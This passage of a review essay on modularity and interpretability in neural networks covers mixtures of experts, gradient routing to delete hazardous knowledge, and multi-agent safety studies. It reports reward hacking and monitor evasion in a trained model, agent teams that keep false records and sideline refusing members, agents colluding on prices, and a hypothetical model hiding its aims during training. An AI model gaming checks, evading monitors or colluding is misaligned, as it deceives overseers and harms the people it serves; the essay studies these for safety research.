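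The group also corrected Goodfire's figure. Tigges and colleagues had kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, which is 7.8%. They had left alone a shared expert that is always on. Counting its neurons too, the model kept about 18%, which is what one would expect if the shared expert has 512 neurons:

(320 + 512) ÷ (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%.

When inneratom-ai ranked all these active neurons together, the model needed only 12% of them to do nearly as well as it did with the full set, though that still makes it less sparse than the original figure suggested.

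Despite its title, the post doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token, and each could still be easy to describe. The group plans a separate study of the 90% estimate. The post's figures are more useful as a measure of how much there is to read. At one second per description, a person would need 79 hours to read about the 286,000 neurons needed for a single token.

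### Superposition may be in the residual stream

Cammarata's critics and supporters could both be partly right if superposition happens outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer that is well trained and close to full capacity, but not in the neurons.

The residual stream has a greater need for compression. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total, and they all write to the same 768 numbers. Only 768 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so many of the neurons' outputs have to overlap. Two random directions in a space of that size overlap by about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. If 1,000 neurons are active with a strength of 1, their accidental effects on a component that reads one direction will typically add up to

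√1,000 × 0.036 ≈ 1.1,

slightly more than a real signal of the same strength. Training can choose better directions than chance would. But Linsefors thinks that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably cost more than it gained. She adds that Goodfire's method for splitting weights found fewer pieces in use in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas a network that computed many more things than it has neurons should have needed more. That argument is only as reliable as the method, which rewards using few pieces.

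In theory, neurons can do what Linsefors doubts they do. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a one-layer MLP that approximately detects, for every pair of m features, whether both are present. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. The number of neurons needed grows roughly as m^(2/3), which is 100 for 1,000 features, though constants and logarithmic factors would raise it. They showed that suitable weights exist, but not whether training ever finds them.

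One small trained network had seemed to be a real example because it appeared to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the network's success to an accident in the set-up, which mixed some of the inputs into the answers it was trained to give. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

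If Linsefors is right, neurons can be clean without their connections being clean. A researcher can calculate how strongly one neuron affects a later one by comparing the vector the first writes with the weights the second uses to read, but part of the result may come from accidental overlap between the two. Nearly every neuron will then seem slightly connected to nearly every neuron in later layers, and researchers will have to work out which of these connections the model depends on.

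### Would the descriptions hold on unfamiliar text?

All of these results also depend on the text the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that people study a model's internals largely to anticipate what it will do in new situations, so success on familiar documents is not enough. The post suggests more difficult material:

- patterns that the model has never seen and must learn from the prompt
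- random words, and strings known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that training gives special weight
- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards

It also offers a simple standard, that an explanation should help people predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

This objection has some force, because explanations of neurons changed with the dataset in 2021 research that Shone and Dunlap cite. The Goodfire study answers part of it by using text written to excite the neurons, which goes beyond ordinary documents, but that text was meant to match the descriptions. If a neuron described as responding to courtroom scenes also responds to one unusual kind of jailbreak, more courtroom text won't reveal the second response, and a random sample of documents may never include the jailbreak. A better test would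 use an adversary to search for text outside the description that still makes the neuron fire. This matters most for rare and dangerous behaviour, which a sample of ordinary text is least likely to contain.

### Design can matter without modules

Cammarata found dense models and mixtures of experts roughly similar, and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. If this holds, dividing a model into experts does little to make its neurons readable. Expert neurons can look unusually selective, but inneratom-ai found in two models that much of this selectivity came from measuring each neuron only on the tokens its expert received. Almost any neuron looks more specialised on a narrow selection of text. One that responds to both river banks and savings banks will seem to respond only to savings banks if all the text is about finance. When the group sorted the same tokens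 with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the model's router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

In InceptionV1, by contrast, changes unrelated to modularity made neurons much easier to read. Engineers had introduced these changes to help deep layers learn. Design also mattered in Saha and colleagues' small recurrent networks, where whether two unrelated tasks used separate neurons depended on the type of neuron. Both cases involved ordinary networks, trained only to perform well and with no modules imposed. Weight-sparse training also produces readable parts, but it needs at least 100 times as much computing power. If a modular network is easier to read, researchers therefore have to check that other differences in its design are not responsible.

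### Readable neurons and an understood network

Some researchers were enthusiastic about the essay, but *Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that didn't make the underlying problems easier. He said this before Tigges and colleagues published tests that went well beyond a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

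Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone can know the main job of most neurons in a model and still not know how thousands of them together produced a particular answer. Neurons also exist only in the MLP layers, so descriptions of them leave out how attention selects the information it moves from one token to another. A label like "John" describes what a neuron adds, but not why that name was needed at that point in the sentence.

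So readable neurons don't yet show that people can understand a large network without separable modules. They do make it easier to start, because researchers can experiment on the network itself without first training a second network and worrying about what it missed. Cammarata says the retrained InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. A good test would be to have him predict the network's mistakes on new photographs, as Gao and colleagues did with their circuit for counting brackets.

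## Do modular networks perform better?

If modular networks were more capable, developers would build them for that reason alone, and people who want to understand them would benefit too. Biology makes this seem plausible, because organisms have parts that keep working when biologists move them, such as protein subunits that still function when fused to other proteins. But when people simulate evolution on a computer, copying the best designs with random changes over many generations, they usually get designs without separable parts. *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post, looks for an explanation of this contrast in the work of Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon.

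### Evolving modules

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both their inputs are 1. One goal was to calculate (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR means exactly one of the two inputs is 1. When this goal stayed the same, evolution typically produced compact circuits without modules. In other runs, the goal switched every 20 generations between this formula and (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z). Both formulas need the same two XORs, and these circuits evolved a module for each. When the goal changed, mutations that rewired the modules spread quickly.

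A fixed goal works against modules because it favors shortcuts between them. Suppose a circuit has to output both x XOR y, which takes four NAND gates, and x AND y, which takes two, for a total of six if the parts are separate. The first gate in the XOR part already calculates x NAND y, which the AND part only has to reverse, so a shortcut from that gate to the AND part saves a gate. If only five gates are available, only the circuit with the shortcut can get both outputs right. The shortcut does harm only if the XOR part later has to change, since a new design might no longer calculate x NAND y. With a fixed goal, the XOR part never has to change, and even circuits that start out modular lose their modules as shortcuts make them perform slightly better.

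It is unclear how often natural environments change in this modular way. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested another possible cause of modularity, a penalty on connections. Their networks received eight pixels as input and had to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and the right. Half of the runs selected networks only for accuracy across all 256 possible images. The other half also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, although this affected selection only 25% of the time. After 25,000 generations, the two groups differed clearly.

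| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and low connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Runs that put left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The modularity score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network. The last two rows come from extra runs that began with networks already perfect at the first task, so a better start doesn't explain the faster adaptation. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results.

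When Clune and colleagues searched for good designs directly, they found perfect networks at every level of modularity, so the best modular networks did no better than the best non-modular ones. They suggest that the penalty on connections helped because fewer connections had to be set correctly during evolution. The task also divides naturally into left and right. On a task that needed all eight pixels together, the penalty still made networks more modular, but to a lesser degree.

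According to *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, modules can also arise when one set of genes has to produce different patterns of activity in different parts of an organism, because modules keep the patterns from interfering with each other. A language model is somewhat similar because it has to do many tasks with one set of weights.

### When designers supply the modules

Neural networks learn through small adjustments to their weights, which is different from mutation and selection. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 networks on artificial tasks to find out whether modules help them too. In the simplest task, each example contained two numbers and a label for the rule that applied. Each rule was a different weighted sum, such as 2a + 3b. The researchers compared four designs:

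- an ordinary network that received the numbers and the label
- a network with as many modules as rules, which learned from both the numbers and the label how much each module should contribute
- the same, except that the contributions could depend only on the label
- a network in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule

The last design performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. Networks that had to learn how to divide the work usually beat the ordinary ones, but often only slightly, and the ordinary networks sometimes did better when there were few rules. Training tended to leave some modules unused while others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules rose from 2 to 32. Most of the potential benefit came from specialisation, which training alone didn't produce.

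These networks saw new examples at every step of training, so the experiment could not show whether modules help when data is scarce. In theory, they can help a great deal. For example, a machine might have six dials with ten settings each, where each dial controls a separate part of the result. The dials have a million combinations, all of which are new cases to a learner without modules that treats each combination separately. If a learner had one module per dial and could tell which part of the result each dial controlled, it could see every setting of every dial in ten examples. It would need no more examples if the machine had a seventh dial.

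In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) derived how many examples networks need to learn tasks with a modular structure. The number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the task for an ordinary network, but doesn't depend on it for a modular one. To exploit this, they developed a learning rule for modular networks that improved performance on modular tasks with many dimensions, including on inputs unlike the training data. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that a penalty inspired by noise in biological neurons makes a network's connections modular and improves its handling of new combinations.

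Modules help most when the same sub-tasks recur in new combinations, the training data covers few of those combinations, and the modules match the sub-tasks. The last condition is the hardest to meet for a language model, because nobody has a list of the sub-tasks involved in writing.

### How a mixture of experts works

The modular design in widest use, the mixture of experts, doesn't need such a list. It replaces the MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and handles each token in four steps:

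1. A router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of weights to give every expert a score.
2. A standard function, softmax, turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one.
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the largest shares and skips the others.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its share.

For example, with four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the shares are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the layer's output is

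0.64 × (output of expert 1) + 0.24 × (output of expert 2).

Some models first rescale the two shares to 0.73 and 0.27 so that they sum to one.

The layer saves computation by skipping experts. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters that uses only about 1 billion for each token, so it needs roughly a fourteenth of the computation of a dense model of the same size. Skipping experts doesn't save memory, because the next token may need any of them.

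Wang and colleagues also trained a dense model that uses 1 billion parameters per token. After 130 billion tokens of training, the mixture of experts scored 37.5% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and the dense model scored 33.0%. The modular design is clearly better for the same computation per token, but it has about 14 times as many parameters, so its advantage may come more from its size than from any useful division of labour.

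Several ways of dividing tokens among experts seem to work about equally well. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared five quite different routing designs in small models and found the models equally good at predicting text. *Self-Routing* (2026) removed the trained router and read the routing scores directly from the token's vector, with little change in performance. Random routing was substantially worse. The choice of expert therefore has to depend systematically on the token, but it needn't follow categories that people would choose.

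Left alone, a router may send nearly everything to a few experts, much as training left modules unused in the networks that Mittal and colleagues studied. Developers prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use:

penalty = n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here n is the number of experts, f is the fraction of tokens an expert receives, and P is its average share. If four experts each receive a quarter of the tokens and each have an average share of a quarter, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If one of the four receives every token with a share of 1, the penalty is 4.

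Spreading tokens evenly across experts doesn't guarantee that each token goes to a good one, though. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) tested four trained models by sending tokens to experts the router hadn't chosen, using the same amount of compute. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in difficult reasoning, some of these alternatives consistently gave the right next token a higher probability than the router's choice did. Training evaluates only the route the model takes, so the router gets no direct information about better ones.

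### Do experts specialise in topics?

Wang and colleagues found that routing in their standard model mostly followed features of the wording, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, rather than the specialties that the word "expert" suggests, such as medicine or law. The model spread the words of a single document over many groups of experts. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to each exam subject, scores fell by about 10 percentage points.

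*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) explains why topics needn't determine routing. The router only takes weighted sums, so tokens with similar vectors must go to similar experts, whatever makes the vectors similar. Prompts on different subjects used almost the same experts while the model was processing them, and the routes diverged only when it began generating text. Because routing depends on the vectors, understanding it is at least as hard as understanding them.

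Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found experts that specialise more narrowly than by topic, in tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. They also tested how well single neurons in 12 models could identify each of 58 concepts. Neurons in experts did better than neurons in dense models, especially when the router chose a small fraction of the experts.

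This comparison probably makes the experts look better than they are. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it, and a neuron can look more selective than it is when tested on a narrow range of text. They also used the best expert in the whole model for each concept, which gave the mixtures many more chances to succeed.

An expert can also have several unrelated specialities. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's features should all fall into one group if the expert has one topic, and into about 16.6 groups if the features are random. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they fell into 11.3 groups on average.

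Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixture. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they interfere less if they share an expert. The penalty for uneven use can also encourage mixing if training applies it to a small batch of text. If the batch contains mostly medical documents, the router has to spread medical tokens over all the experts to use them evenly.

The clearest evidence of recognisable specialities is from November 2026. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, studied what experts contribute instead of how often the router chooses them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of a whole layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token. Because this output is a weighted sum, the strength of an active feature divides exactly among the experts:

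strength = g₁(w·u₁) + g₂(w·u₂) + … + g₈(w·u₈) + b

Each g is an expert's share, each u is that expert's output, and w and b are fixed numbers for the feature. In layer 30, the largest contributor to a feature supplied an average of 51% of the total positive contribution, although the largest router share averaged only 23%.

Many of the features that an expert contributed to most shared a theme. A language model classified 87% of those for expert 50 as being about Java programming, compared with 2% for the other experts. For another expert, 78% were about geometry, compared with 2% for the others. But expert 72 covered both coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness, the sort of mixture that Lasy and colleagues describe. About 28% of the experts dealt with things like punctuation, language and names, which a list of school subjects would leave out.

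These findings are compatible if a router chooses an expert for many kinds of text but the expert adds much to the output for only a few. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) likewise finds that experts serve several subjects but receive more tokens from those for which they have more specialised neurons. Zhuo and colleagues haven't yet tested whether removing the Java expert harms Java programming more than other tasks, so their results show what experts contribute but don't establish functional modularity.

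### Making experts follow topics

Wang and colleagues designed EMO so that people can use groups of its experts separately. During training, the router averages the share it gives each expert over a whole document and uses those averages to select a pool of experts. Every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Different documents can have different pools, and nobody labels the documents by subject. The pool's size varies at random so that the model learns to work with groups of different sizes. The researchers measured how evenly the model used its experts across many documents at once, because the usual penalty for uneven use would have spread each document over too many experts.

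The groups of experts came to match subjects such as health and American politics. When the model used only a quarter of its experts, chosen for each exam subject, scores fell by about 1 percentage point. When it used an eighth, they fell by 3 points, compared with 15 for the standard model. This shows that a small group is enough for its own subject, but not that the model can handle other subjects without that group.

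Wang and colleagues say that the complete model matches a standard mixture of experts, but after a trillion tokens of training it was slightly worse on four of their five sets of tests.

| Tests | Standard | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| School mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

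The same four were lower after 130 billion tokens, so the constraint may really reduce performance. The difference is small, and EMO can be the better choice when computer memory is limited. A group of 32 experts from the full model did at least as well as a model with 32 experts trained from scratch.

Other designs aim more directly to make networks easier to understand. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) makes the router more likely to select experts with more readable activations. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) makes each expert so small that its output can vary along only one direction, and lets researchers read the expert's speciality from the router. But only 15% of the experts specialised in a recognisable category, such as time, geography or finance.

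### Will competition favour readable models?

Whether modular networks perform better depends on the task and on which resources developers lack. Language models are always trained to predict the next token, and a fixed goal like this favours shortcuts between parts. But text also combines the same grammar, facts and skills in endless new ways, which should favour modules. Ordinary networks are only slightly clustered, which suggests that the pressure towards modules is weak, or that training responds to it in ways that clustering doesn't measure.

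Competition has already made one kind of modularity common, because skipping experts saves computation. But that saving gives developers no reason to prefer experts that people can understand, since routers with very different arrangements perform equally well. Understandable experts have to be a side effect of something else developers want. Sparser routing might produce them, if the cleaner neurons that Herbst and colleagues report still appear in a fairer comparison. Saving memory might too, since a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers has a reason to choose one whose medical experts work without the rest.

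A loss of one or two points on a test is much easier to accept than the hundredfold increase in computing that weight-sparse models need, or that Shah expected developers to refuse. But EMO is a small model, and its modularity gives only limited insight into how it works. Knowing which experts handle medicine doesn't explain how they produce a diagnosis, because each expert is still an MLP whose weights nobody designed.

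## Are modular networks safer?

Few developers would pay a hundred times as much to train a readable model, but many might accept slightly worse performance for a safer one. There are good reasons to expect a modular network to be safer. If a dangerous ability is in a known part of the network, a developer can monitor that part or delete it. A component with one narrow job can do only limited harm by itself. And if components exchange information in a standard format, people can inspect what passes between them without understanding what happens inside.

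The engineer Eric Drexler applied similar ideas to advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Services would develop new services, so progress would not require a single general agent with its own long-term goals. People could also have one service propose a design and a separate one look for flaws in it. The boundaries Drexler describes are between services, so each service could still be an ordinary network that nobody understands.

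Security engineers have a related rule, called least privilege, of giving each user only the permissions a task requires. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to the knowledge in language models. A vaccine laboratory could use a model with virology knowledge, while a parcel company's customers use the same model without it. With ordinary networks, doing this reliably means training two models on different text, which is very expensive.

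### Choosing where a network learns

During training, the gradient gives the rate at which the error would change if a particular weight increased slightly. Ordinary training uses it to adjust every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to choose which parts of a network learn from which data. In its simplest form, it multiplies each gradient by a mask:

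change in weight = −(learning rate) × (mask) × (gradient)

The mask is 1 if the current text may change the weight and 0 if it may not. Suppose a passage about viruses gives a gradient of 0.3 for a weight in the general part of the network and 0.4 for a weight in a region reserved for virology. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training would change the two weights by −0.03 and −0.04. With routing, the first weight has a mask of 0 and doesn't change, while the second has a mask of 1 and still changes by −0.04. Knowledge of virology therefore accumulates in the reserved region, and after training the developer can delete it by setting that region's weights to zero.

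In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used this method to confine knowledge of biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a small language model. They trained the model on Wikipedia with three rules.

| Type of text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Biology region only |
| Labelled as something else | Everything except the biology region | Everything except the biology region |
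| Unlabelled | Whole network | Whole network |

The second rule teaches the rest of the network to work without the biology region, so that deleting it does less damage.

Leaving labeled biology text out of the training data is simpler than routing it, but labels are never complete, so some biology text would remain. Routing works better when labels are missing, because once a region has learned something about a subject, it also seems to absorb much of what the network learns from related text. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that number too. They attribute this to the region already helping to predict the related text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

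Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge a model stores outside the region meant to hold it. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, left 144 million tokens of the Spanish unlabelled, and then deleted the region meant for Spanish. The model still predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Larger models stored less Spanish outside the region, though the largest in this experiment had only 64 million parameters.

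### What deletion costs and how long it lasts

Early results were mixed. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about dangerous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. The researchers then repaired the model with a little training on educational text and tried to restore its knowledge of virology by retraining it on two documents. The loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on dangerous biology and 0.03 higher on educational text, so the removal was selective but modest. In a smaller model with complete labels, deletion withstood retraining no better than a standard unlearning method once the researchers accounted for the damage to general performance.

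Shilov and colleagues did much better. They deleted biology from the Wikipedia model, then retrained it on data that was half biology until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model.

| How they removed biology | Retraining steps needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 350 |
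| Routing and deletion | 350 |

The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology text. The original training data had 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7%, or about 137 million, were biology, so restoring the subject took roughly two thirds as much biology text as the original data contained. Routing required 5–6% more computing to reach the same performance on general topics, a tiny increase compared with that of weight-sparse training. But this model had 254 million parameters, too few for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities, so the evidence concerns how well it predicts text.

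Roland and colleagues extended the method to several subjects and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Labels on the training text determine what each module learns, and the network has no trained router, unlike a mixture of experts. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of a model. At every size, deleting modules worked about as well as never training on their subjects, and the difference between having a module and lacking it was greater in larger models.

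To measure what remained after a deletion, the researchers found the point in training at which an ordinary model predicted the same text equally well. With half the labels missing, the score for deleted subjects averaged 60%, compared with 85% for filtering. The score stayed well above zero partly because general knowledge of language helps a model predict text on any subject.

The modules also worked together. Virology performance stayed the same when all four were on, although the network had never trained that way. The researchers also trained small add-on modules separately on top of a finished model. These were about as good when used one at a time, but performed worse in combination. If the labels are complete and users need only one subject, storing the knowledge separately may therefore matter more than routing.

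In these tests, an attacker had only about half a million tokens to restore a subject, and the researchers don't know how the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot would affect the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the company has not used the method in any production model and may never. It also describes a deeper problem: some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. For example, a module labelled "virology" also contains what a doctor needs to treat influenza.

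### Ordinary networks often hide what they seem to forget

Developers of ordinary networks usually try to remove knowledge after training, but it often comes back. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger simulated an attacker who retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. They then tested the models on other forgotten facts that nobody could infer from the first set. According to the abstract, this recovered 88% of the original accuracy. The models can't have learned the other facts from the retraining, so most of those facts must still have been in the weights.

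In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, gives the figures. Some models chose the right letter on multiple-choice questions only about 25% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then ignored the letters and compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

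Interventions support this conclusion. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers. For two of the unlearning methods, removing a single direction from the models' activity raised how often the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge or retained it in a form this test could not detect.

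*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post on LessWrong, offers an explanation. Most unlearning methods barely change the weights, so the machinery behind an ability remains and a little retraining reconnects it. A developer could try to find that machinery and change only that, but *Mechanistic Unlearning*, a 2025 paper, found that how well the results last depends heavily on the method used to locate the components. Routing avoids this search because the developer chooses the location before training.

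### Removing a bad habit

Removing knowledge from a model is different from removing a tendency to misbehave, because a model can know about hacking without doing it. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to reward hacking. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model arithmetic puzzles to solve in code. The model could earn full reward by solving a puzzle, by replacing the test with one that always passes, or by deleting the check that it had used each number only once. An automatic monitor could detect only the replaced tests.

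When the researchers penalised whatever the monitor caught, the model stopped replacing tests and instead deleted the check in about 26% of its attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the problem was solved.

Ward and colleagues then added two groups of neurons to the model. Training on attempts that the monitor flagged changed only the group the researchers planned to delete, while training on all other attempts changed both groups. The monitor no longer affected the reward, so the model earned no extra reward by evading it. Before the deletion, the model replaced tests in up to 38% of its attempts. Afterwards, it almost never hacked. On a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more than before training.

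The kinds of hacking that the monitor couldn't detect never became common, probably because the model was already earning full reward from the kind it could. In other settings, undetected hacking might become common and could train the part of the network that the developer keeps. The method also fails if the model does nothing but cheat during training, because that part has no honest attempts to learn from. Deleting the module sometimes removes useful skills too, and performance was often lower than with a simple penalty. Until someone deletes the module, the complete model keeps misbehaving, which matters little for arithmetic puzzles but could be dangerous for an agent with access to real computers.

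### Harmless parts, harmful wholes

A developer who relies on modules for safety has to assume that a system built from safe modules is itself safe. Wentworth, who used transistors to show that understanding a system's parts does not guarantee understanding the whole, similarly argues that a system made entirely of harmless tools can be an agent that pursues goals. Transistors and wires are harmless tools with no goals of their own, but if such an agent can be built at all, it can be built from them.

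Suppose one of Drexler's services makes plans, another writes code, a third runs it, and a simple loop sends the results back to the planner. None of the three is an agent, but together they can pursue a goal for as long as the loop runs. Limits on each service help only if someone also limits how people connect the services.

Wentworth is less pessimistic about groups of well-meaning agents. If each agent is capable enough to predict how its actions will affect the whole group, it can choose actions that make the group behave well. The argument fails when no member understands the whole system, as in a large company or a system that gives each small piece of a problem to a limited AI. A component too narrow to do much harm by itself is therefore also unlikely to detect the harm it contributes to.

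Safety engineers know this problem from accidents in which no component failed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and that reliable components don't guarantee it. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost during its descent in December 1999. It sent back no data from the landing, so investigators could identify only a probable cause.

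Each of the lander's legs had a sensor to detect contact with the ground. Engineers knew that the jolt of the legs unfolding, high above the surface, could briefly produce a false signal. The software probably stored that signal. At a height of 40 metres it began to use the sensor readings, treated the stored signal as a touchdown, and shut down the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. The legs and sensors behaved as expected, and the software met its written requirements, but those requirements didn't mention the false signal. Testing each part against its own specification would not have revealed the danger.

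Leveson's method for finding such problems starts from the system's control structure, meaning who or what can issue each command and what information comes back. For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, fail to give it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. For the lander, they would have asked what might cause the engines to shut down early. Modular designs still need this analysis, but their identifiable parts and connections make it easier.

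### Teams of agents that behave well alone

The closest experimental evidence comes from teams of AI agents. Each agent is a complete language model, so these teams are only an analogy for modules inside a single network, but researchers can compare how the same model behaves alone and in a group. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, an AI consultancy had to write a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wanted higher profits. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns worked together by email, while a single agent did the same work with instructions to imagine a discussion among those roles.

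The teams produced better but less ethical business plans. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Some of this gap arose because the single agent refused tasks more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers excluded refusals. An AI judge gave these scores, and human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams found a gap too.

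The emails help explain the difference. Agents working on a narrow part of the problem lost sight of ethical limits that applied to the whole. When an agent's safeguards led it to refuse to take part, the others stopped emailing it and passed their work to more cooperative colleagues, so the final proposal didn't reflect the refusal. Adding reviewers alone did not eliminate the difference.

Shen and colleagues designed the tasks to create conflicts and don't argue that every model behaves this way. In a smaller experiment by a commentator, described in Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a team of agents also gradually began keeping false records, while a single agent in the same scenario did not. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes more generally that a group may lack the safe properties of its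 members and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has.

Readable interfaces helped here, because the researchers could see from the emails how the refusals disappeared. But inspecting or closing a channel may not stop bad behaviour. *When AI Agents Clash*, a news article about an Anthropic study, describes agents that coordinated their prices. After the researchers removed the agents' private channel, the agents matched prices "to the penny" through public listings. Every message was an ordinary price, so only the pattern showed that the agents were not competing.

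### Which dangers have a location?

Modularity helps most against misuse of knowledge that developers can identify in advance and do without. If they delete a virology module before releasing a model's weights, users will find it much harder to restore the knowledge than after ordinary unlearning. But if they keep the module for trusted customers, anyone who steals the complete weights gets it too. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, so other safeguards would still be needed.

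Separating modules does not by itself address harm that arises from how they interact, or dangers that nobody has thought to label. It is also hard to see how it would isolate a model's aims, because an aim can influence how the model uses everything it knows, whereas a topic such as virology appears only in some documents. Ward and colleagues isolated a bad habit because their monitor could detect some examples of it. If a model behaved well throughout training in order to pursue a different aim later, the monitor would have no bad behaviour to detect.

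A readable model can still have bad aims. If people could read those aims, they could refuse to release the model, as Filan proposed, but they would need some other way to give it better aims.

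## What should interpretability research aim at for ordinary networks?

Nearly all models in use are ordinary networks, which have no labelled place for aims, so anyone who wants to read a model's aims has to search the network for them. Researchers disagree about how much of the network they need to explain first. Some still want a complete account of how it works. Others think they will do more good by solving one safety problem at a time, translating a model's internal states into words, or controlling what the model learns.

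### Reverse engineering the whole network

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) described the original ambition. In the passage testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues compare interpretability research to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this would explain safety problems systematically and perhaps help people anticipate problems in models not yet built.

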